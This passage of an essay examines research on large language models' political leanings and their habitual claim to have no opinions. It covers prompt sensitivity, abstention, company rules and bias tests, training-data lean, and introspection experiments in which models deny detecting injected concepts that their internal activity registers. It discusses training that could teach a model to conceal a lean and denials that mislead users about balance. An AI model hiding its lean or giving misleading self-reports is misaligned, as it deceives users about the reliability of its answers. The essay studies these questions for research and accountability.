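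*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of prompts on 43 models, using 92 questions from a large American election survey. The usual prompt told the model to pretend to be a voter. The researchers compared the answers to this prompt with the answers to other prompts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the 33 models that answered at least half of the questions under every prompt, kappa averaged about 0.7 when the researchers reworded the instruction or no longer asked the model to pretend. When they asked for an answer "as an LLM", several of the 43 models stopped taking positions, but kappa stayed above 0.6 among the 33. These 33 models gave mostly the same answers whether they were told to answer as a voter or as an LLM.

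Stability also depends on the issue. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 mostly international disputes. They then added counterarguments, gave both sides' arguments, reversed the question or, for most models, translated it. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, the model kept its original position throughout. Grok 3 mini changed its position on 5 issues and a small Mistral model on 19. A short counterargument reversed GPT-5's answer that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring. No model changed its answer on whether the Palestinians are oppressed.

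### How both results can hold

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because each share of variation depends on what the researchers varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model normally scores −5 and another −3. A change of wording moves either score up or down by 0.2. The difference between the models then contributes a variance of 1² = 1, and the wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04, so the model's share is

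1 / (1 + 0.04) ≈ 96%.

Now suppose that half of the prompts come from a conservative, which moves both models 4 points to the right. The asker contributes a variance of 2² = 4, and the model's share falls to

1 / (1 + 0.04 + 4) ≈ 20%.

Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the opening phrase of the question. In every prompt, they told the model that it was answering "a standardized political attitude survey for academic research" and allowed only a fixed set of options. Their results are therefore compatible with the large effect of a conservative asker in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment.

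A political lean can also carry over to some tasks but not others. In the Sakhawat study, models' economic scores on the three questionnaires correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so a model that could predict its score on one could probably predict its scores on the others. But these scores did not significantly predict the errors the models made when judging the political slant of 1,063 news articles. Scale names can mislead too. The Political Compass social axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian, but its correlation with another questionnaire's authority scale was only 0.03, compared with 0.72 for a scale of cultural progressivism.

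Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked models to vote as Supreme Court justices. On survey questions, a typical model took one political side in roughly 82 percent of its answers, as estimated from their variance. On court cases, where the text rarely makes the liberal side obvious, the split between the two parties' positions was about 55 to 45. The lean did appear, however, when the researchers gave five models the political questions from 1,019 real ChatGPT conversations and had a panel of three other models judge the replies. Most replies were neutral, but all five models gave more liberal replies than conservative ones, by 7 to 24 percentage points.

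### What happens when a model may abstain

Many assistants tend to avoid answering political questions, and allowing them to abstain can change the result greatly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this effect using 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, rather than political questions. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more to get each model's stated ranking. To get a revealed ranking, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which an action served one value at the expense of another. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relationship.

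When the models had to choose every time, the match varied widely. Letting them answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the questions about values improved the match, which rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Abstaining probably removed comparisons on which the model had no clear preference and left the preferences that also guided its choices.

But when the models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the match for many of them fell to around zero or below. Some models abstained nearly every time, and the researchers left abstentions out of the rankings. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that abstains on 90 percent of them decides only 12, and each value appears in an average of 1.5 of those. A ranking based on so few choices is mostly noise, so a low match doesn't show that the model's stated values are false.

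Based on these results, a political test could let the model say "it depends" when it forecasts its answers but require a choice on the questions themselves. If the pattern carries over, the forecasts it does make should be more accurate. The researcher would also have to record how the model answers when it is free to abstain, since that is what many users will see. A model that forecasts a left-wing choice and then says "it depends" may still have correctly predicted what it would choose if pressed.

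Telling a model what it values did not reliably make its choices more consistent with those values either. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values into its system prompt before the dilemmas, many models' choices matched the ranking less well. An accurate description of a model's general principles may therefore do little to predict its particular choices.

### What a forecast has to specify

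A forecast of a model's political answer is useful only if it specifies the question's wording, who is asking and the answer format. "Would you give a left-wing answer on taxes?" specifies none of these. A better request would be: "Suppose a user says she is a conservative Republican, then asks whether you agree that the rich are too highly taxed. You must choose one of four options, from 'strongly disagree' to 'strongly agree'. Would you choose one of the two that agree?"

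A test that doesn't specify who is asking could mark a correct forecast wrong. Suppose a model gives left-wing answers to 75 of 100 questions when the user is anonymous and to 30 when the user is a conservative. Forecasting a left-wing answer every time would be right 75 percent of the time in the first case but only 30 percent in the second. A model that forecast left-wing answers for the anonymous user and non-left-wing answers for the conservative would be right 75 and 70 percent of the time. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show privileged access, because an outsider who has read about sycophancy could make the same forecasts.

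Asking a model to predict its answers sounds like research, so the model may forecast what it would tell a researcher. The prompt should therefore give the same information about the user when the model forecasts its answers and when it answers the questions. Researchers also need to recalculate the consensus baseline for each kind of user, since other models will adapt their answers to the user too.

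*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) offers a way to vary the format of a self-prediction test. It tests models on politicians' social media posts. For each post, the model answers five direct questions, including ones about agreement and support, and also writes a reply and a comment. A self-prediction test could ask the model to predict each of these responses separately. This would show whether the model can tell when its written responses will be more balanced than its direct answers.

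A model that accurately predicts its questionnaire score may still be unable to predict its vote on a real policy. Knowing its left-right position would have helped Grok little in predicting its votes on the Swiss referendums, whereas the prediction "I would reject nearly everything" would have been right 94 percent of the time. Broad self-descriptions are even harder to score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models treat their default stance as centrist, but their answers to individual statements place them on the libertarian left. They seem to be wrong about the questionnaire, though "centrist" could still fairly describe what they write in another setting.

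### Whether changing answers make the denial true

A model whose political answers depend on the prompt can be read as having no settled position, in which case it is roughly right to say that it has no opinions. One reply is that people's answers also change with the wording of a question and with who asks it. Survey researchers have studied these effects for decades, and few would conclude that nobody has political opinions.

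Röttger and colleagues accept the comparison but think that models are much less stable than people. They did not give people the same set of prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and newer models seem steadier when only the wording changes. Models are more consistent than most voters across different questions. The median American voter in Aldahoul and colleagues' data gave about 73 percent of their answers on one political side, compared with roughly 82 percent for a typical model. But these figures don't measure whether the answer to any one question stays the same.

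The effect of a conservative asker is harder to dismiss. If one sentence about the user can move a model from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones, the model seems to agree with whoever is asking. But if it also leans left with a student, a retiree and an academic, its claim to have no political opinions is still a poor guide to its answers.

The claim to have no opinions also fits some issues better than others. It is reasonable for GPT-5 on the causes of the Arab Spring, where a single counterargument reversed its answer. It is much less reasonable where a model gives the same answer under every prompt researchers have tried. A model could describe both cases more accurately, and in terms researchers could check, by saying that its answers tend to lean left, that they shift right if the user seems conservative, and that on some subjects they hardly move.

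## Where the denial comes from and whether it hides knowledge

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, includes approved sample replies in which the model denies having political opinions. When a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", one of the approved replies begins "I don't have any opinions on that" and offers to present several views. When another user asks whether the model prefers the current president or the former one, the approved reply is that it has no "personal political beliefs".

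OpenAI therefore allows a no-opinion claim but doesn't require one. It also approves a reply on affirmative action in which the model calls the topic complex, gives both sides and asks for the user's view, without mentioning whether it has opinions.

In a third example, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The approved reply is now "No", followed by an argument, and OpenAI marks "I don't have any opinions on that" as a violation because it doesn't follow the developer's instruction. The model's usual denial might still be sincere, since here the developer has asked for a performance. But OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction, and such a user couldn't tell whether a reply was a performance or a sincere report.

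The rules also require a model to take some moral positions, such as saying clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. A model that follows them can't truthfully claim to have no moral opinions, at least in the everyday sense of "opinion".

The models could plausibly have learned these rules in training. In the first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to give the rules to the people who produce data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that parts of the draft came from documents it had already used for this. By October 2025 it was training its models to follow the rules, though they didn't yet do so fully. In Opper's poll, GPT-5.4 replied, "I do not have personal political beliefs", which is almost exactly the approved wording, but this is a single reply and the phrase is common. OpenAI revised the rules in August 2026, and the summary in its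 *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change on political opinions.

### What the companies reward

Anthropic has trained its models to be reticent on some political subjects. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has trained for since early 2024 by rewarding replies that fit them. One trait describes a model that is generally happy to share its views but doesn't think it is its "place to offer an opinion" on subjects such as abortion and gun control. A model can fit that description without denying that it has an opinion. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic wants Claude to be honest as well as helpful, and the company's September 2026 system prompt says that Claude needn't deny having opinions.

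Another of the traits is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A model can earn this reward either by having no lean or by hiding one, so this training could teach a model to conceal a lean even if it never trains the model to deny one.

Both companies also test their models for political bias, and neither test requires a model to deny having opinions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model penalizes five faults, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and refusing a political question without good reason. To avoid both of these, a model has to discuss the topic without taking a side, and "I don't have opinions, but..." is an easy way to begin. Training a model to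 score well could therefore encourage the denial even if nobody intended it.

OpenAI approves replies in which a model says it has no political beliefs, but its models sometimes present political views as their own. OpenAI found that this was among the three most common forms of bias when its models showed any. It estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show political bias, but that estimate includes replies on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes, so we can't infer much from it about how often political replies are biased.

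Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. It measures whether the model helps both sides equally well, whether it mentions opposing views and whether it refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for equal treatment, GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Llama 4 scored 66 percent. None of these measures covers what a model says about itself, so a model could get the same score whether or not it claims to have no opinions.

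### Apps and developer access

The same model may deny having opinions in a company's app but not when developers use it through an API, an interface that connects their own software to the model and lets them write their own instructions. Anthropic puts its rules on political balance in the Claude app's system prompt and says that developers using the API don't have to follow them. Anthropic has found that system prompts can substantially change the replies.

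OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own fixed rules first, then its system messages, the developer's instructions and the user's requests. Neutrality on contested questions is a default that developers and users can override. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where it doesn't want other companies' customizations to introduce biases that make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

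These arrangements could explain why an app refuses a question about how to vote while the same company's model answers it through the API, but so could a filter, a different version of the model or a different reasoning setting. Without the instruction to stay neutral, the model might pick an option only because the prompt asks for one, so the API answer doesn't show that the app is hiding the model's real opinion.

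OpenAI's general rules forbid models from avoiding a topic just because it is controversial, so a flat refusal in ChatGPT would more likely come from a narrower rule about elections.

If a company publishes its app's system prompt, researchers could ask the model the same questions through the API with and without it. If the denial disappeared without the prompt, the prompt would be the likely cause. If it remained, training would be more likely, although OpenAI can add system messages that developers don't see. Comparing different models also requires using the same setup for each. In Anthropic's bias test, the Claude, Grok and Llama models had system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini didn't, so some of the score differences may come from the prompts.

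### Before and after assistant training

A lean and a denial can enter a model at different stages. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied this with OLMo 3, an open model for which both the training data and several intermediate versions are available. They sampled documents from each stage and had other language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

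| Training stage | Documents with a political lean | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Later pre-training | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| Instruction tuning | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Training on preferred answers | 2.3% | 4.46 |

The data for assistant training contained less politics, but what it did contain was more one-sided.

The researchers then tested the model after each stage on 239 policy statements, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and sampling repeatedly. In all eight policy areas, such as migration and social welfare, the model leaned the same way at every stage, and only the strength of the lean differed. The pre-trained version, called the base model, often failed to follow the instructions, and its lean was not statistically significant in two areas.

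Across the eight areas, the lean of the answers also correlated closely with the lean of the training data, at 0.92 for the base model and its main pre-training data and 0.96 for the instruction-tuned version and its tuning data. But eight areas are a small sample. The four pre-training collections in the study also had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so OLMo 3's answers would probably have correlated almost as well with data it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues caution that the correlations don't show causation.

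Rozado, in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, found a stronger lean in models that had gone through assistant training. He asked base and conversational models to write about European parties and about political ideologies, and a grader model scored the tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive):

| Subject | Base models: left, right | Gap | Conversational models: left, right | Gap |
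|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | +0.09, −0.04 | 0.13 | +0.71, +0.15 | 0.56 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.21, −0.06 | 0.27 | +0.79, +0.24 | 0.55 |
| Extreme ideologies | −0.18, −0.46 | 0.28 | +0.06, −0.77 | 0.83 |

Some of the increase may be an artifact of base models' incoherent replies, which shrink the measured gap if the grader scores them as neutral. For example, if half of a base model's replies were incoherent and scored 0, a true gap of 0.54 would appear as 0.27. But neutral scores can only pull an average toward zero, and the tone toward right-leaning ideologies went from slightly negative in base models to positive in conversational ones, so assistant training changed more than coherence.

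Neither study counted denials. The best evidence on when they arise is still Šekrst's search, which found "I don't have personal opinions" often in OLMo 2's tuning conversations and never in the Pile. Together, these results suggest that the lean usually comes first and the denial later. The suppressed-knowledge reading requires that order, since there has to be something to suppress, but we would also expect it if the model had merely learned a stock phrase.

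Researchers could check this directly with the intermediate versions of OLMo 3. They could give each version the start of a conversation in which a user asks an assistant about its politics, then count how often the continuation includes a claim to have no opinions. If the rate rose sharply after instruction tuning while the direction of the lean stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the denial was trained separately from the lean.

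### Separating avoidance from lean

When a model avoids a question, a score for its lean has to treat the missing answer somehow. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, handled this with item response theory, a method from psychology that estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each test question from the same set of answers. Here the "person" is a model, and the first stage estimates only whether it avoids a question:

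P(avoid) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β))).

In this formula, θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political questions, and β is the level of that tendency at which a model is equally likely to avoid or answer the question. The parameter α measures how sharply the question separates avoidant models from others. The paper has a minus sign in the denominator, evidently a misprint, since it would allow negative probabilities. If α = 2 and β = 0.5, a model with θ = 1.5 has a probability of e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 88 percent of avoiding the question. For a model with θ = −0.5, the probability is 12 percent.

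The second stage uses only the answers that take a side and estimates how far left or right they are. A model that avoids taking sides on nearly everything therefore doesn't count as centrist for that reason alone.

The researchers used 105 statements on economic and social issues and asked each model for free-text replies in 105 rounds. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, the small model Llama 3.2 1B, and copies of both that they had trained on liberal or conservative material. Another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer":

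| Version | ChatGPT 3.5, share avoided | Llama 3.2 1B, share avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Trained on liberal material | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Trained on conservative material | 1.66% | 12.56% |

Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models mostly avoid political positions and are less biased than earlier studies claimed. The two models they tested did mostly avoid positions, but the conclusion about bias is weaker, because ChatGPT took a side on only about 8 of the 105 statements per round, and those may not be typical of the rest. The original models also scored between their liberal and conservative copies, which the researchers treat as a sign of balance, but a mildly left-leaning model would score there too.

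The method also classifies each reply as either avoidance or a position, although a reply can contain both. In some of the replies that Röttger and colleagues read, the model chose no option but argued for only one side. A reader would notice the lean, but the method might still count the reply as "prefer not to answer".

The researchers reached ChatGPT 3.5 through the API, so its avoidance of political positions didn't depend on the ChatGPT app. A short round of further training almost eliminated the avoidance in copies of the model, so the model was able to take positions. But this training also taught the copies which positions to take, so their answers don't show what the original would have said. It would be more informative to train a copy to answer directly about food, films and sports, without any political examples, and then test its politics. If its political answers matched the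 forecasts the original made while denying any opinions, the denial would look more like a habit that hid real information.

### A signal behind the "no"

The clearest evidence that a model's "no" can hide information comes from experiments that insert a concept into its internal activity, as Lindsey did with Claude. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that processes text in 64 successive layers. They found the pattern of activity that distinguishes a request to talk about a concept, such as cats, from a request to talk about anything. They added this pattern to the middle layers while the model processed the opening of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought.

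Because the text of the opening was fixed in advance, the model couldn't infer the answer from anything odd it had written. The researchers measured the probability that its next word would be "yes":

| Prompt | Nothing inserted | Concept inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question plus a document arguing that models can introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

When given only the question, the model almost always denied that anything had happened. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the activity at an earlier layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an insertion, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 and came close to 100 percent around layer 60. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, before the model answered.

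The activity also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted. They measured 0.61 bits with the question alone and 1.05 bits with the document. Both amounts are more than noise would give, but far below the roughly 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) that perfect identification would give.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the models said they had detected nothing, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal in the middle layers, then fell in the late layers. Inserting a concept lowered the ratio on ordinary questions with the answer "no", so the models weren't just becoming more likely to say "yes" to everything.

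The meaning of the signal is less clear. When Qwen detected an insertion but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about 75 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can notice that something is unusual without knowing what. Some of the "yes" answers were also plainly false. In one setting where Qwen detected insertions well, it said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

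*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) is more skeptical. Its model seemed to detect some insertions with up to 97.3 percent accuracy, but a general shift toward answering "yes" explained the strong results for early layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw almost no such shift on questions with obvious answers, but saw shifts of up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. A question about injected thoughts is probably confusing to a language model too, so the obvious questions aren't a sufficient control.

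Even if the signal is genuine, training may not be what suppresses it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested:

- People who rate answers may have penalized claims to unusual abilities.
- Pre-training text may contain few examples of AI systems that can introspect.
- The model may answer "no" to unfamiliar questions by default.

Only the first would make this a trained denial. Some evidence for it comes from a different model, Gemma 3 27B. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recount, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* weakened the activity associated with refusals, and detection of insertions rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The same work found that the model could not detect insertions before post-training, so the training that suppresses the reports may also create the ability behind them.

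### What a suppressed political signal would look like

These experiments show that a model can carry information relevant to a question and still answer as if it didn't, but not that this happens with politics. Researchers insert a concept briefly and control when they do it, so they know when "no" is wrong. A political lean is a pattern across thousands of possible answers, and people disagree about whether having one makes "I have no political opinions" false.

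Middle layers also aren't a reliable record of what a model believes. When "yes" becomes less likely in late layers, those layers could be suppressing a correct answer or correcting a bad first guess. In the insertion experiments, researchers can tell which it was because they know what they inserted. If the middle layers leaned toward "yes" when a user asked "Do you have political opinions?", nobody could tell whether this was hidden knowledge or a tendency to continue the text as a human would.

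A better political version would ask about something measurable, such as "Do your answers on taxes usually favor the right?" Researchers could put this question to copies of a model trained to lean left or right on taxes, and measure the probability of "yes" at each layer. Suppose every copy answers "no", but at layer 60 the probability of "yes" is 70 percent in the right-leaning copies and 10 percent in the left-leaning ones. That difference would be a suppressed signal about the lean. If the probability were 70 percent in every copy, a general shift toward "yes" would be a better explanation.

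The researchers should also ask the same question about a different, named model. If the probability of "yes" rose just as much for that question, the right-wing training might have made "right" a more likely answer to any political question. A signal would best support the suppressed-knowledge reading if it followed each copy's own lean, appeared only when the question was about that copy, and disappeared before the answer.

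The prompt's effect on accuracy is another reason for caution. The document about introspection helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Qwen was most accurate when given meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". If a prompt designed to overcome a political denial produced "Yes, I lean left", the prompt might have uncovered information or just made that answer more likely. Researchers would have to check the answer against the model's measured lean, as they would any other self-report.

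### Whether the denial is dishonest

Under OpenAI's rules, a model can lie by making an intentionally untrue statement or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Declining to share an opinion isn't a false statement, but it could be dishonest in some cases by the second standard. If a user asks for a model's view on abortion and it declines, the user knows that something may be missing. But if the user asks for a neutral summary and gets a one-sided one, a remark that the model doesn't share opinions misleads the user further, because it suggests that the summary is balanced.

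A claim to have no opinions is easier to fault because it can be false. But it may be true if having an opinion requires reflective commitment, as Dennett holds. OpenAI could reasonably have that sense in mind when it approves the reply "I don't have personal political beliefs". Its rules forbid even white lies, so it presumably doesn't consider the reply a lie.

Showing that a model is lying would also require showing that it represents the denial as false. Neither accurate forecasts about AI assistants nor flat denials like those on PropensityBench show this. The hidden signals in *Latent Introspection* are closer to such evidence, but they concern inserted concepts. Present evidence supports calling the denial misleading in many settings, but not calling it a lie by the model.

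A company can be responsible for a misleading denial even if its model has no access to the evidence against it, just as a car dealer who has seen a bad inspection report is responsible for writing "no known faults" on the card his salesman reads from. OpenAI writes sample denials for its models and also measures their political bias, so it can check the denials against its measurements.

OpenAI could reply that its own evaluation found its models stayed close to objective when the question was neutral or slightly slanted. In the *Washington Post*'s test, though, most of an OpenAI model's short answers gave only the left-leaning side. Someone who had seen that result would have good reason to tell users about it, whether or not the model has beliefs in a philosophical sense.
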